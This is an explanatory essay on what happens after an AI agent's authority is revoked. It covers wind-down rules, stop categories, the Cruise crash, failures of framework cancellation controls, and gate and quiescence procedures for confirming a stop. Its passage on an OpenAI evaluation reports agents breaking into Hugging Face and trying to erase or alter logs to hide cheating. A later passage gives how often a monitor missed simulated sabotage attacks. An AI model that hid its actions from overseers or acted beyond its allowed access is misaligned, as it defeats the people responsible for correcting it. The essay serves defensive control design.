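# What an AI agent may still do after its authority is revoked

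## What revocation ends and what it leaves running

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model chooses and carries out actions to reach a goal. It calls other programs, edits files, sends messages and places orders. It acts for a *principal*, the person or organisation that can withdraw its authority. The agent's *mission* is the task the principal has approved, together with the authority that comes with it. A mission can last minutes or weeks. On a long one, the agent rarely does everything itself. It schedules jobs for later, rents machines and passes parts of the task to other agents.

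*Revocation* is the principal's withdrawal of the authority for a mission before the mission is complete. The principal may have changed its plans, found a mistake in its instructions or lost trust in the agent. By then, some of the work is usually finished and some has not begun. The rest is half done or will happen without further action by the agent, and the difficulty is deciding what anyone may still do about it.

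The law offers little guidance so far. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contained binding requirements about stopping a system, and none gave a complete account of how to coordinate an interruption, what to preserve, or when operation may resume. The EU AI Act requires that people be able to halt a high-risk system "in a safe state", but Perez points out that such provisions are rarely detailed enough to settle what counts as a safe state.

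### Authority, permissions and credentials

*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) defines a party's *authority* as the scope of what it may do, meaning the resources it may access and the effects it may produce. The paper reserves *permission* for a single allowed operation within that scope, such as reading one database. A *credential* is data, such as a password, key, or token, that a party presents to a service to show who it is or what it may do. A *token* is a string that one system issues and other systems accept as proof, usually for a limited time.

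An agent's credentials often don't match its authority. Zhou and Zhang describe a user who allows an agent to send one summary to one named contact. The system that issues the agent's token turns this into a general permission to send mail. The mail service correctly accepts the token as genuine, but it would deliver the summary to anyone because it never received the user's limits.

An agent can also hold valid tokens for a time after it loses its authority, much as a dismissed employee's door card may open the office until security deactivates it. In *AAuth Mission* (Hardt, 2026), a draft protocol for approving agents' tasks, tokens that the agent already holds stay valid until they expire, even after someone suspends the mission. *Mission-Bound Authorization for OAuth 2.0* (McGuinness, 2026) accepts the same delay after a revocation.

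*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for legal infrastructure around AI agents, points out that revocation ends an agent's actual authority but does not by itself end its *ostensible* authority at common law, meaning the authority outsiders may assume the agent has because the principal led them to believe so. In the English case *Drew v Nunn* (1879), a principal's insanity had ended his agent's actual authority, but the principal was still liable to a trader who did not know of the insanity. If courts treat an AI agent's orders the same way, a supplier who accepts an order an hour after revocation may be able to hold the principal to it.

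### Revocation compared with pausing, expiry and removal

Several other events also stop an agent from working, and they leave its unfinished business in different positions.

| Event | What ends | Can the mission go on afterwards? |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | The authority, for the time being | Yes, once the principal resumes it |
| Expiry | The authority, at a time limit fixed in advance | No, it needs a new approval |
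| Completion | The authority, because the work is done | There is nothing left to do |
| Cancellation of one task | One piece of work inside the mission | Yes, the rest continues |
| Revocation | All authority for the mission, with work unfinished | No, it needs a new approval |
| Removal of the agent's identity | The agent's standing to act in any mission | Not with this agent |

In Hardt's draft, which is exploratory and lists no known implementations, a suspended mission can resume, but a completed, revoked or expired one cannot. A suspended agent has a reason to keep its locks and reservations, because it may need them again soon. Revocation removes that reason. Expiry can leave the same unfinished work as revocation if the agent is running late, but the deadline was known in advance, so the agent could have planned for it.

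Cancelling one task does not always stop the work. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) notes that the Model Context Protocol, which connects agents to tools, and A2A, which connects agents to each other, both treat cancellation as a cooperative request. The receiving system tries to stop, but its acknowledgement does not guarantee that the underlying work has ceased. The agent also keeps its authority for the rest of the mission, so it may try the task again another way unless the principal forbids it.

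An agent may be working on several missions at once, and losing authority for one need not affect the others. Removing the agent's identity goes much further. South (2025), in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, argues that when an organisation retires an agent or suspects it has been compromised, it should remove the agent's identity from every connected system, not just revoke its current credentials. Kushwaha (2026), in *SCIM Agent Governance Extension*, a draft standard for the records that companies keep on their agents, adds a quarantine for cases under investigation, which blocks all access and freezes the agent's record and the evidence.

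South and Kushwaha differ on what should remain at the end. South would purge the agent and all its entitlements. Kushwaha would keep the record in read-only form, so that past actions stay traceable to the agent that took them, and would make a company register a new agent if it still needs the function. Kushwaha's version seems better for an agent that leaves work half done, since somebody will have to find out what it left behind.

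### Why the work can go on without the permission

Revoking a permission changes what other systems should accept from the agent, while stopping a process (a running program) ends one activity on one machine. It is easy to do either without the other.

A process can end while its effects continue. Zhu and Wang describe an agent that places a message in a remote queue and makes a reservation with an outside provider. Its controller then cancels the task and receives a success response, revokes the agent's token, and sees the agent's program exit. All three observations are correct, but the queue had already accepted the message, and a remote worker can still pick it up and turn the reservation into a real effect. The exit showed only that one program had ended. Revoking the token applied to that token, but did not determine what would happen to credentials derived from it or to work that other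 services had already accepted. Most of the paper is about a method for proving that such leftover work can no longer take effect.

*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) reports tests of the software that surrounds a language model and runs its commands. In each of three trials, testers interrupted a 30-second command, and the software immediately reported that it had aborted the command before completion. The command still ran to its end and took effect every time. These results show that a report of a successful stop can be false, but three trials on one program cannot show how common the fault is.

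A process can keep running, and keep having effects, after its permission has ended. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) gives an example in which an agent prepares a software deployment under an approval that the owner then revokes. The software has not changed, so a service that checks only for the right version still lets the deployment through.

Santos-Grueiro also tested this with agents that fixed bugs and then published the result. A service that checked only the state of the resource applied all twelve production changes whose approval had been revoked, while a service that checked the approval at the moment of writing applied none. In a separate set of tasks, five models received no signal that their authority had changed. All five mostly completed the work anyway, even where they had a tool that would have revealed the change. Timely notice prevented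 nearly all unauthorised effects for three of the models and fewer for the other two. Some apparent defiance after a revocation may therefore come from agents that did not know about it.

A process may also properly keep running after a revocation. Zhu and Wang consider a remote worker that serves two sources of authority at once. If one withdraws, shutting down the worker would cut off valid work for the other.

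What revocation can prevent depends on how far each piece of work has progressed. Zhou and Zhang go through the stages for data and requests. Revoking access to a data source blocks future reads but does not affect information the agent has already stored. Once the agent has submitted a request, preventing its effect requires the cooperation of the service executing it. Information that has reached its recipient cannot be recalled. If a request times out and nobody knows whether it went through, revocation blocks a second attempt but does not resolve whether the first one succeeded.

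Whether revocation stops an effect depends on whether the effect has passed its *commitment point*, the moment after which it will happen without further authorisation. Zhu and Wang use the idea in this sense and treat later delivery or settlement as part of the same commitment. Santos-Grueiro instead draws the line at the last moment when the system can still withhold the effect. The two moments can be hours apart. For example, a scheduler might check an agent's authority when it accepts a job at noon and not check again before running the job in the evening. Revoking the agent's authority in the afternoon would not stop the job, because it passed its commitment point at noon, but somebody with access to the scheduler could still delete it before it runs. Effects between the two moments are the troublesome ones, because they can still be prevented, but only if someone takes further action.

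### A database migration revoked at 14:00

The following example is constructed, and no real incident lies behind it. A company has told an agent to move 1,000,000 customer records from an old database to a new server. At 14:00, with 600,000 records copied, the company revokes the mission. This is how things stand at that moment:

- The agent has locked the old database against writes, so that records do not change during the copying. Staff and customers can look up a record but cannot update it, and the lock stays on until someone releases it.
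- A second agent, working on the first one's instructions, is emailing customers about the move in batches.
- A scheduled job will delete the old copy at 18:00.
- The new server is a rented one, and it bills by the hour.

Suppose the agent's program ends at 14:00 and nobody does anything else. The copying stops, which is presumably what the company wanted. The old database stays locked, so a customer who has moved house cannot correct an address. The second agent keeps announcing a move that is no longer happening. The rental charges build up. At 18:00, if the scheduler does not recheck the agent's authority, the job deletes the old database, including 400,000 records that exist nowhere else unless the company has a backup.

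Revocation affects these things to very different degrees. It can block the copying immediately if the database or the new server checks for current authority instead of accepting the agent's old token. Customers have already received some of the emails, a mail service may be holding others, and the second agent has yet to send the rest. The company has four hours to prevent the deletion. The hosting company has a contract and may not know that anything has changed.

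There are at least seven things that somebody could do after 14:00:

- release the lock, so that staff and customers can update the old database again;
- cancel the deletion;
- stop the emails;
- end the rental, which halts the charges and gives up the 600,000 copies on the new server;
- write a status record of what the agent has copied, sent and scheduled;
- brief a successor, whether a person or another agent;
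- finish the copying, with 400,000 records to go.

Every item on the list requires access to some system or information, and the company has just withdrawn the agent's authority to use either for this mission. Taken literally, the revocation forbids canceling the deletion just as much as copying another record.

Designers of agent systems already expect some activity after revocation. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a reference architecture for multi-agent systems, includes a procedure for revoking authority in the middle of delegated work. Under this procedure, the runtime (the software that runs the agents) starts no new work, cancels or contains actions in flight depending on their kind of side effect, and reports any agents further down the delegation chain that it cannot reach. Audit records then list what the agents completed before the revocation and what exposure remains.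 If the revocation takes longer to spread than the system's declared limit, people step in.

*Residual actions* are actions that stay permitted after revocation for a purpose other than completing the mission, such as containing an action already under way or recording what remains exposed. The architecture assigns much of this work to the runtime, though there are several other options. The company with the locked database needs to decide, preferably before 14:00, which of the seven acts should stay permitted, who should carry them out (the revoked agent, the software that runs it, another agent, or a person), and within what limits of time, access and cost.

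## Whether a revoked agent should be allowed to do anything at all

A company that revokes a mission can end all of the agent's activity at once and permit nothing further, which is a *hard stop*. The alternative is to let some residual actions go ahead. The argument for doing so has four premises:

1. Some of the states that a hard stop leaves behind are harmful.
2. A few further acts would avoid the harm.
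3. People can identify those acts, and set limits on them, before the mission starts.
4. The principal can trust someone to carry them out.

The argument needs all four. If a hard stop does no harm, there is nothing to repair, and if nobody is fit to carry out the acts, listing them doesn't help. Even if all four hold, the acts are only worth permitting if they prevent more harm than mistakes and misuse are likely to add.

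A hard stop ends the agent's activity but doesn't affect anyone else's authority. In the migration example, a database administrator could still delete the 18:00 job under her own authority. Supporters of hard stops therefore don't have to accept the loss of 400,000 records, because they can say that people should do the cleanup. The remaining dispute is about cases where people don't know what needs doing or can't do it in time.

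### The case for stopping at once

A hard stop is the same instruction for every mission, so nobody has to predict which locks an agent will hold or argue about whether a given act counts as cleaning up. According to IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, two members of the US Congress introduced a bill in July 2026 that would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the technical ability to halt them.

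A complete shutdown is also quick to verify. In *Safe AI Evaluation*, a proposal for testing AI agents without endangering anyone outside the test, Lu (2026) points out that checking one specific safety condition can be easier than doing the agent's task. A simple program can check whether a process is still running. It is much harder to check that an agent is using its database access only to release a lock, because the answer depends on what the agent is trying to do.

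A hard stop leaves no time for misuse. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The timeline in OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 shows how much such agents can do in a short time. On 5 July, staff noticed unusual activity on an internal software server, which agents had been using to exchange messages and reach the internet. They rebuilt the server overnight and closed one of the security holes. Less than two days later, agents reached the internet through the rebuilt server, and on 11 July they got into Hugging Face. Hugging Face's credentials appeared on the agents' message board 26 minutes after its internal configuration first leaked. This is evidence against giving a capable agent a long wind-down, though only indirect, because rebuilding a server is not the same as revoking a mission.

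A hard stop is easier to order than to carry out. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* notes that a strong AI system runs across many computers, so it can't be stopped by unplugging one machine. According to Gulf News' *AI’s kill switch*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre advised in August 2026 that emergency controls may need to restrict network access and cut the links between agents and the infrastructure running their models. These difficulties don't favour allowing residual actions, because an agent that winds down first must still be shut off afterwards, and someone has to make sure that it is.

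### Controlled stops in machines and vehicles

Designers of industrial machinery faced this choice long before there were AI agents, and their standards allow both answers. IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories, which Universal Robots' *Stop Categories*, part of a robot manufacturer's documentation, explains for a robot:

- **Category 0:** the power goes off immediately.
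- **Category 1:** the robot comes to a controlled stop, and then the power goes off.
- **Category 2:** the robot comes to a controlled stop, and the power stays on.

Control Design, a trade publication, illustrates the difference with a cold mill, which holds metal sheet under high tension. If an operator cuts the power, the tension stays on the sheet, which may break and damage the equipment. A category 1 stop first lowers the tension at a set rate. The first two premises hold here, since the sudden stop leaves a dangerous state and one further act removes it. But if there is a fire, Control Design recommends category 0 despite the risk to the equipment, because people have to get out at once.

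Manufacturers choose a machine's stop category in advance. Schneider Electric's *What is the difference between Stop Category 0, Stop Category 1* explains that the choice depends on the machine's risk assessment and functional requirements. Under a general restriction described in wenglor's *Stop Category*, a machine may use categories 0 and 1 to shut down in the event of danger, but category 2 only to change the operating mode.

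The categories carry over to agents fairly well. Category 0 is a hard stop. In category 1, the agent may complete a short list of residual actions, after which all access ends. In category 2, the agent stops working but keeps its credentials, which is a pause and leaves too much in place for a revocation. Category 1 access should end at a fixed time, whether or not the agent has reported that it is finished, because otherwise a slow agent could extend its own access.

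The comparison is also weaker because an agent can use a few more minutes of database access in many ways, whereas a motor with a few more seconds of power can do little except turn, and the mill lowers its tension the same way every time. The machinery standards are therefore good evidence that controlled stops are sometimes necessary, but little evidence about whether an agent should perform them.

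Automated vehicles are closer to agents because they have to choose how to stop. SAE J3016, the vehicle industry's reference document for driving-automation terms, calls the result a *minimal risk condition*. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, warns against taking the name literally. The term means only a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash, not necessarily to the lowest possible level, so a car stopped in a busy lane may qualify.

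An agent's *safe state* has to meet a stricter test than stability. People must be able to leave the affected systems as they are, without the agent, and no avoidable harm should follow. After a hard stop at 14:00, the half-copied database is stable, but it is not in a safe state because customers can't update their records and a deletion is due at 18:00.

UN Regulation 157 adds a period for handing over control. It sets approval rules for automated lane keeping systems, which take over driving, and according to the United Nations (2020) it came into force in January 2021. When the driver must take over again, the system issues a *transition demand* and keeps driving during the transition period between the demand and the takeover. The regulation's introduction, which MarkLines reproduces, requires a safe handover and a system that can stop the car if the driver doesn't respond appropriately.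 Amendments that took effect in January 2023 raised the maximum speed to 130 km/h and, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157*, added provisions on lane changes and minimal risk manoeuvres.

The transition period, during which the system keeps driving until someone takes over, applies when the system asks to give up control. A driver who wants control back can override the system at any time. Revocation is more like the override, except that the principal may have no one ready to take the agent's place. That gap is a reason for someone to keep the situation stable, but it doesn't justify the agent continuing its task, which here means copying more records.

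Stopping an agent can set off new activity. Lu describes a program that expects a regular signal from the agent and starts a task when the signal stops. Engineers build such programs so that, for instance, a standby machine takes over when the main one fails. Suppose that in the migration a standby program resumes the copying whenever the agent has sent no signal for five minutes. After a hard stop at 14:00, the standby would restart the copying at 14:05 unless the database refused its requests.

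In this case, a hard stop doesn't even stop the work. Lu proposes disabling the waiting task before stopping the agent and, if a service must continue, having a trusted replacement take over first.

Many missions contain nothing of the kind. If an agent is summarising reports when its authority ends, a hard stop leaves half a summary and does almost no harm. Stopping an agent built into a company's operations can be more disruptive. McEachran (2026), in *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*, warns that a kill switch could disrupt day-to-day work and advises organisations to plan for a shutdown. The first two premises are therefore true of only some missions, and somebody has to check whether they apply to a given mission before it starts.

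### The Cruise crash and the limits of planning

A *wind-down rule* is fixed before the mission starts and lists the residual actions, their limits and who carries them out. It is useful only if people can tell in advance which acts will be safe. An accident in San Francisco in October 2023 shows that people can misjudge this even for an act whose purpose is safety.

On the evening of 2 October, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian who had entered a crossing against the signal. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The law firm Quinn Emanuel and the engineering consultancy Exponent were commissioned to investigate. Quinn Emanuel examined the company's dealings with regulators in a report that Cruise (2024) filed with the California Public Utilities Commission, and Exponent analysed the technical causes. Koopman, a safety researcher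 at Carnegie Mellon University, combined their timelines.

The taxi hit the woman at 18.6 mph, ran over her and stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact, with her underneath. About a twentieth of a second later it started moving again, to pull over and reach a minimal risk condition, and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. She survived with severe injuries.

Designers had planned the pullover manoeuvre in advance to leave the car somewhere safer. The car pulled over because it had classified the crash as a side impact. Carrier Management (2024) reported Exponent's finding that the car had misidentified the woman's location, the part of the car that hit her and its own location. Exponent found no hardware or software failure. The manoeuvre worked as designed, but the car should have stayed still.

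Remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, when it was already pulling over. Koopman argues that a brief wait for their help would have been justified, despite public pressure to keep traffic moving. Critics had complained for months about stranded robotaxis blocking streets, and he suggests these complaints may have influenced the design. He also argues that no vehicle should move after a collision until it is clear where everyone nearby is, including anyone who might be underneath it.

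A much cruder check ended the dragging. The woman's body resisted the car's motion and a wheel began to spin. The car detected that it was not moving properly and slowed to a halt 8.8 seconds after the impact, without recognising that a person was trapped. Without this check, it might have dragged her up to 100 feet. This fits Lu's point about verification, because a car can check whether its wheels are turning properly without identifying what happened in the accident.

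Cruise faced severe consequences, as much for its account of the crash as for the crash itself. On 24 October, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended its driverless permits and accused it of failing to disclose the pullover. Quinn Emanuel found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed officials on 3 October. Staff played or tried to play the full video at those meetings, but connection problems probably disrupted several showings, and nobody pointed out the dragging. The firm did not find evidence establishing intent to mislead. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles in November, its chief executive resigned, and it later cut its workforce by 24%. Michigan Public (2024) reported that Cruise had paused driverless rides in all its markets and that the US Department of Justice and the Securities and Exchange Commission were investigating.

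The accident shows that a list of permitted acts must also state when each act is safe, and that someone or something has to check those conditions at the time. Nobody had revoked any authority in this case, though, and one accident can't show how often planned safety manoeuvres do harm.

The same problem could arise in the migration. Ending the server rental at 14:00 loses 600,000 copies, which is tolerable because the old database still holds every record. But if the deletion job had run early because of a scheduling mistake, those copies might be the only ones left, and ending the rental, which would still be on the list, would destroy them. Cancelling the deletion is much less risky because, if the agent is wrong about the situation, the worst likely result is that the company keeps an old database longer than it needs to.

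People can identify in advance, with reasonable confidence, some acts that a revoked agent may still do, mainly those that would do little damage if the agent has misunderstood the situation. Acts that destroy something or can't be reversed should wait for an independent check. If no check is available in time, the agent should leave things as they are unless waiting is clearly worse.

### Who can be trusted to carry out the acts

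The answer depends largely on why the principal revoked the mission.

| Reason for revocation | What is in doubt | Who should carry out the residual actions |
|---|---|---|
| Changed plans | Nothing about the agent | The agent, within the wind-down rule |
| Error in the instructions | The instructions | The agent, for acts that do not rely on them |
| Error by the agent | Its understanding of the situation | The agent only for acts that something else can check |
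| Suspected misconduct | Its aims and its reports | A supervisor program or a person |
| Compromise by an outsider | Who is directing it and who holds its credentials | A supervisor program or a person, with separate credentials |

If the company has merely decided to keep its old database, the agent is probably the best candidate to clean up. It has the details of the lock it took and the job it scheduled, and nothing has happened to make it less reliable than it was at 13:59. Bringing in someone else would take time and might introduce new mistakes.

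An error by the agent is harder to deal with. The Cruise car chose its next move using the same mistaken picture that had led it to misclassify the crash. If a database agent has confused two customer tables, it may release the wrong lock or cancel the wrong job while trying to help. The agent can still give useful information about what it did, if somebody checks its answers against the database's own records.

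Revocation for misconduct is a different problem because the agent may not cooperate. When OpenAI investigated the models involved in the Hugging Face incident, it found that they sometimes tried to erase or alter their outputs or message logs to hide that they had cheated on a test. None of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors saw. OpenAI could still establish what had happened because it had records the models could not alter.

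An agent suspected of this kind of behavior shouldn't decide what needs cleaning up or have the access to do it. Permission to cancel a scheduled job, for instance, could let it cancel a security scan. The promise of a wind-down period might also encourage an agent to leave things in a state that requires one.

If an agent has been compromised, its good behavior offers no protection. An attacker may have taken over its instructions or copied its credentials, and the systems it connects to can't distinguish the attacker from the agent. Any access the company leaves open for cleanup is open to the attacker too, so someone else has to do the cleanup, using credentials the agent never held. Kushwaha's draft standard takes the same approach, with a quarantine that blocks all access during an investigation.

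The principal often doesn't know the reason for a revocation at first. At 14:00 the company may have seen only that the agent was reading tables it had no need to read, which could be a misunderstanding or an intrusion. It seems sensible to act on the worst explanation the evidence supports, and to give the agent a role only once someone has ruled out misconduct and compromise. A principal that revoked authority only because it changed its mind will know straight away that neither was the cause.

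Lu describes how a supervisor program could handle the shutdown. The environment keeps a record that agents can't modify of everything each agent starts or delegates, including scheduled tasks and the permissions they use. When a stop is necessary, a shutdown controller uses this record to find and cancel the related work, revoke access, and disable the schedules and any saved instructions that could restart the work. A separate verifier then checks for running processes, pending tasks and remaining access. In an urgent case, verification comes after the stop to avoid delaying it.

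Lu designed this for evaluations and reports no tests of it. It also depends heavily on a complete record. Without one, the controller may have to stop unrelated tasks to be sure of catching the right ones. Still, the proposal shows that most of the residual actions in the migration don't require the agent. A controller with a record of the lock, the second agent and the 18:00 job could deal with all three within seconds.

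A person is slower than software but can notice that a situation doesn't match the plan. This helps only if there is time to act before the harm occurs. The company has four hours to prevent the deletion, which is enough for an administrator to look at the job and ask a colleague. If the job were due at 14:01, only software could stop it in time. A reasonable division would have the supervisor program handle urgent acts that are safe in nearly any situation and leave acts that require judgement, such as ending the rental, to a person.

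### Plans for automatic shutdown in autumn 2026

According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company responded to the Hugging Face incident by pausing its frontier models in research clusters for all runs that could execute code or use tools with possible internet access. The company then restored a more limited way to run code and reviewed the workloads one by one to decide which could safely resume.

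OpenAI also adopted a rule for future incidents. If its automated monitoring finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The company estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers. Pausing by default is sensible when nobody knows yet whether a mistake or misconduct caused the alarm.

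In early autumn, people still made the decision to stop. The Next Web (2026) reported that OpenAI told two members of the US House of Representatives on 2 September that its engineers were building automated shutdown capabilities. OpenAI's technical report describes one planned step: infrastructure that would terminate an evaluation if the people it pages don't respond within a short time. Axios reported on 10 September that the eventual goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues".

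The case for automation rests on speed. A 30-minute decision takes longer than the 26 minutes that passed between the first leak at Hugging Face and the appearance of its credentials on the message board. But OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. If that is right, early detection would have mattered more than a faster decision.

According to Axios, Anthropic was focusing more on whether AI monitors can spot sabotage than on shutting systems down automatically. Its monitoring can flag suspicious behaviour, delay risky actions and alert people. In tests with 40 specially designed simulated attacks, it missed 20 of them in all ten trials and caught only eight every time. An automatic shutdown that relied on such a monitor would miss many of the agents it was meant to stop.

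OpenAI's plan relies on people to do the work that remains after a stop. In its report, OpenAI promises to clarify who decides on isolating systems, notifying affected parties and approving a restart. This is reasonable for evaluations, where ending an experiment early will seldom hurt a customer. A company that used the same procedure for its database agent could stop the copying fairly quickly, but its customers couldn't change their addresses until somebody released the lock.

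## Stopping tasks that are already queued, delegated or scheduled

After revoking an agent's authority, a company usually looks for three signs that the agent has stopped: a cancellation receipt, a revoked token and an ended process. Zhu and Wang explain what the company can conclude from each sign and what remains uncertain.

| Sign | What it establishes | What may still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation receipt | A service accepted the cancellation or tried to carry it out | Subtasks, prepared effects and messages already passed on can still go through |
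| Revoked token | The issuer no longer honours that token | Services can act on tokens derived from it, on a stored copy of the old permission, or on work they have already accepted |
| Ended process | One program has stopped | Remote tasks, queues and timers carry on |

All three signs can be genuine while an effect is still pending, as with the message in a remote queue described earlier.

Cancelling a task works best early. A service can discard a task that has only been proposed, but a running task may have given credentials to other programs, and one that is about to finish may take effect before the cancellation arrives.

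### Revocations that arrive but don't take effect

Many agent systems put a gateway in front of each tool to check whether the agent may use it. Gateways often keep a local copy of the agent's permission, which saves them from asking a central server every time, but a revocation then has to reach every gateway. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, divide its progress into six stages:

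1. The issuer records the revocation.
2. The issuer's system queues it for sending.
3. A receiver acknowledges it.
4. The receiver stores it.
5. Every gateway starts enforcing it.
6. No forbidden effect occurs during a set observation period.

The researchers tested a revocation that stops after the fourth stage. On 16 cloud machines, they set up an identity server and two receivers, each responsible for four gateways. They then used a network rule to cut the second receiver off from its gateways, leaving everything else working. That receiver acknowledged and stored the revocation. But of the 225 calls in the test, 112 were assigned to its gateways, which allowed them all, and each one changed a file or a database. When the researchers restored the link, the eight gateways refused all 225 calls.

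The result was identical in 30 rounds on each of two separately built systems. About half the calls got through, but that share follows from how the researchers divided the calls between the gateways, so it doesn't measure how often such faults happen in practice.

Liu and colleagues also ran an agent that chose its own calls, on ten tasks from a public benchmark. They revoked its authority after its first tool call. In 20 runs where the revocation took full effect, the agent made 31 more calls and the gateway refused them all. In 20 runs where the receivers had stored the revocation but nothing enforced it, the agent made 344 more calls, which led to 145 changes. The agent was not very capable, and passed the benchmark's own check in only 4 of 60 runs, including those without any revocation.

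Records made up to the moment the receiver stores a revocation can't show whether every gateway will enforce it, however carefully they are read. Suppose two cases have identical records up to that moment. In one, every gateway then enforces the revocation. In the other, one gateway never receives it and lets a call through. A rule that uses only those records must give the same answer in both cases, so it either reports a success that didn't happen or can never report success at all.

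### Stop controls in agent frameworks

Developers usually build agents with a framework, a software library that schedules the agent's steps and connects it to tools. Frameworks come with controls for pausing, cancelling and limiting the time of a run (one execution of the agent). Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested whether these controls do what their names imply. He defines a stop by four conditions:

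- While a run is waiting for approval, no effect that the approval is meant to control takes place.
- An effect that a person has rejected never takes place.
- When a run resumes after a pause, no effect happens twice.
- Once the caller has seen that a run was cancelled or has timed out, no further effect of that run takes place.

The last condition is the closest to revocation. No framework formally guarantees all four conditions. Khan derives them from the controls' names, the documentation and the advice given to developers, and argues that operators will naturally rely on them.

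He tested six frameworks: LangGraph, its JavaScript version LangGraph.js, LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework, OpenAI Agents SDK and CrewAI. None met all the conditions that applied to it. The main tests used small scripted workflows without a language model and recorded exactly when each effect occurred.

Five of the frameworks can pause for approval before an action, but all five let another action take effect during the pause, because it suspends only the branch of work that asked for approval. If an agent asks for approval in one branch and issues a refund in another, the refund can go out while a person is still reading the request, and a rejection then comes too late to stop it. CrewAI only lets people review an action afterwards, so there was no pause to test.

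Khan then ran 1,000 randomly generated workflows on LangGraph to find out which actions a pause fails to stop. LangGraph carried out all 577 effects scheduled in the same step as the pause, but before the decision it carried out none of the 694 that were scheduled for a later step or depended on the approval.

Language models do produce plans of this kind. An effect escaped during the pause in 215 of 1,200 live runs on LangGraph, which were split evenly among four models. This happened in 133 runs with GPT-4o, 56 with Llama 3.3 70B, 26 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and none with DeepSeek's model. The framework let the effect through whenever a model issued the two calls together, and the models differed only in how often they did so.

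Khan wrote the three tasks himself and picked them because they tend to cause the problem, so the 215 runs don't show how often it happens in everyday use. He also examined 431 tool-using turns on a customer service benchmark that he hadn't written. In those turns, the models never batched a harmless lookup with an action that would need approval. However, GPT-4o put two actions that would need approval together, which is more dangerous, in 9 of its 52 relevant batches.

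Cancellation failed in all six frameworks under some conditions. Usually this was because the tool was running on a separate thread, a part of the program that the framework couldn't interrupt. The framework reported the run as cancelled, but the tool's action still took effect afterwards.

Results for timeouts varied more. In LangGraph, LangGraph.js and Microsoft Agent Framework, effects still occurred after a timeout was reported, though Khan had to impose the time limit from outside on LangGraph and Microsoft Agent Framework, which have none of their own for a run. CrewAI kept the caller waiting past the deadline until the work had finished and taken effect. OpenAI Agents SDK rejected a time limit on a tool it couldn't interrupt, and LlamaIndex Workflows passed the test, so the failures are avoidable, at least for timeouts.

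### A gate outside the framework

Khan's remedy is a separate program called SoundGate. Just before a tool does anything with an outside effect, it must send a request to SoundGate, which allows the action, holds it for approval or refuses it. Once somebody cancels a run, SoundGate drops any requests it was holding for that run and refuses all later ones. A leftover thread can keep computing, but SoundGate will refuse any outside action it requests.

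For a cancelled run, the gate acts as a *fence*. It checks requests at the system where their effects would occur and refuses every later request made under the revoked authority. Unlike the framework's own controls, it doesn't have to find and stop every thread, because it refuses these requests even if the threads making them are still running.

With the gate in place, no effects got through during the pause in any of the 1,200 live runs. The gate also blocked the late effects that Khan had found after cancellations and timeouts in the six frameworks. It doesn't seem to interfere with legitimate work. In 20 customer service tasks, it released all 20 legitimate changes and added about a millisecond to each.

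All of this depends on every effect passing through the gate. If a developer forgets to connect a tool, that tool can act as freely as before. Khan therefore also tested operating system restrictions that block a tool's network access to everything except the gate. A forgotten tool then fails with an error, which somebody is likely to notice. Tools can also act by writing to shared files or passing data to other programs on the same machine, and blocking those routes takes further restrictions.

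If the gate goes down, no effects can happen until it is back, which is a reasonable tradeoff for actions that nobody can reverse. The gate also can't recall an effect it has already released. Khan designed both the tests and the gate, so it would be useful for someone else to try to get around the gate.

### Confirming a stop across several services

A gate works where the company controls the tools, but on a long mission, other agents and outside providers handle some of the work, and each keeps its own records. Zhu and Wang propose a procedure for showing that one source of authority, the root, can no longer produce new effects at any of these agents or providers. They call this condition *root-scoped quiescence*. In the migration example, the root is the company's approval of the mission.

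1. **Retire the authority.** A central ledger marks the approval as retired. From then on, nobody can issue, delegate or extend authority under it, but tasks that already have the authority can still use it.
2. **Freeze the list of endpoints.** The same ledger entry fixes the list of services, programs and message channels that work under the approval could reach. It also records which messages are in transit between them.
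3. **Install fences.** Each service that could produce an effect checks the ledger entry and puts up its own fence. After that it refuses any request made under the retired approval, including requests from tasks that started earlier.
4. **Account for work accepted before each fence.** The fences don't all go up at the same moment, so a service may accept a request after the revocation but before its own fence is in place. The service records requests and the fence in a single log and issues a receipt for each request that came first.
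5. **Match messages in transit.** Every message has its own identifier. The procedure has to show that a service on the list accepted it, that a fence refused it, or that it expired under an enforced deadline.
6. **Return a verdict.** The result is *quiescent*, *not quiescent* or *indeterminate*.

Matching the messages is necessary because the services can all accurately report empty queues even though a message can still cause an effect. One service may report just before it receives the message, and another just after sending it. Comparing total counts isn't enough, since one lost message and one duplicate would cancel out.

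The verdict is "not quiescent" if there is proof that something is still live, such as an open task or an unmatched message. It is "indeterminate" if there is no such proof but some evidence is missing, out of date or contradictory. Only a "quiescent" verdict comes with a signed certificate. If one service reports an open task and another doesn't reply, the verdict is "not quiescent", because the open task is sufficient proof.

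A missing reply never confirms that a task has been stopped. If an outside service can't list its pending work, can't refuse requests under the old approval and doesn't set an expiry time, the company can't tell whether the service has nothing left to do or is about to carry out one last order. Waiting longer, asking again or getting the agent's word that it has stopped won't show which is true.

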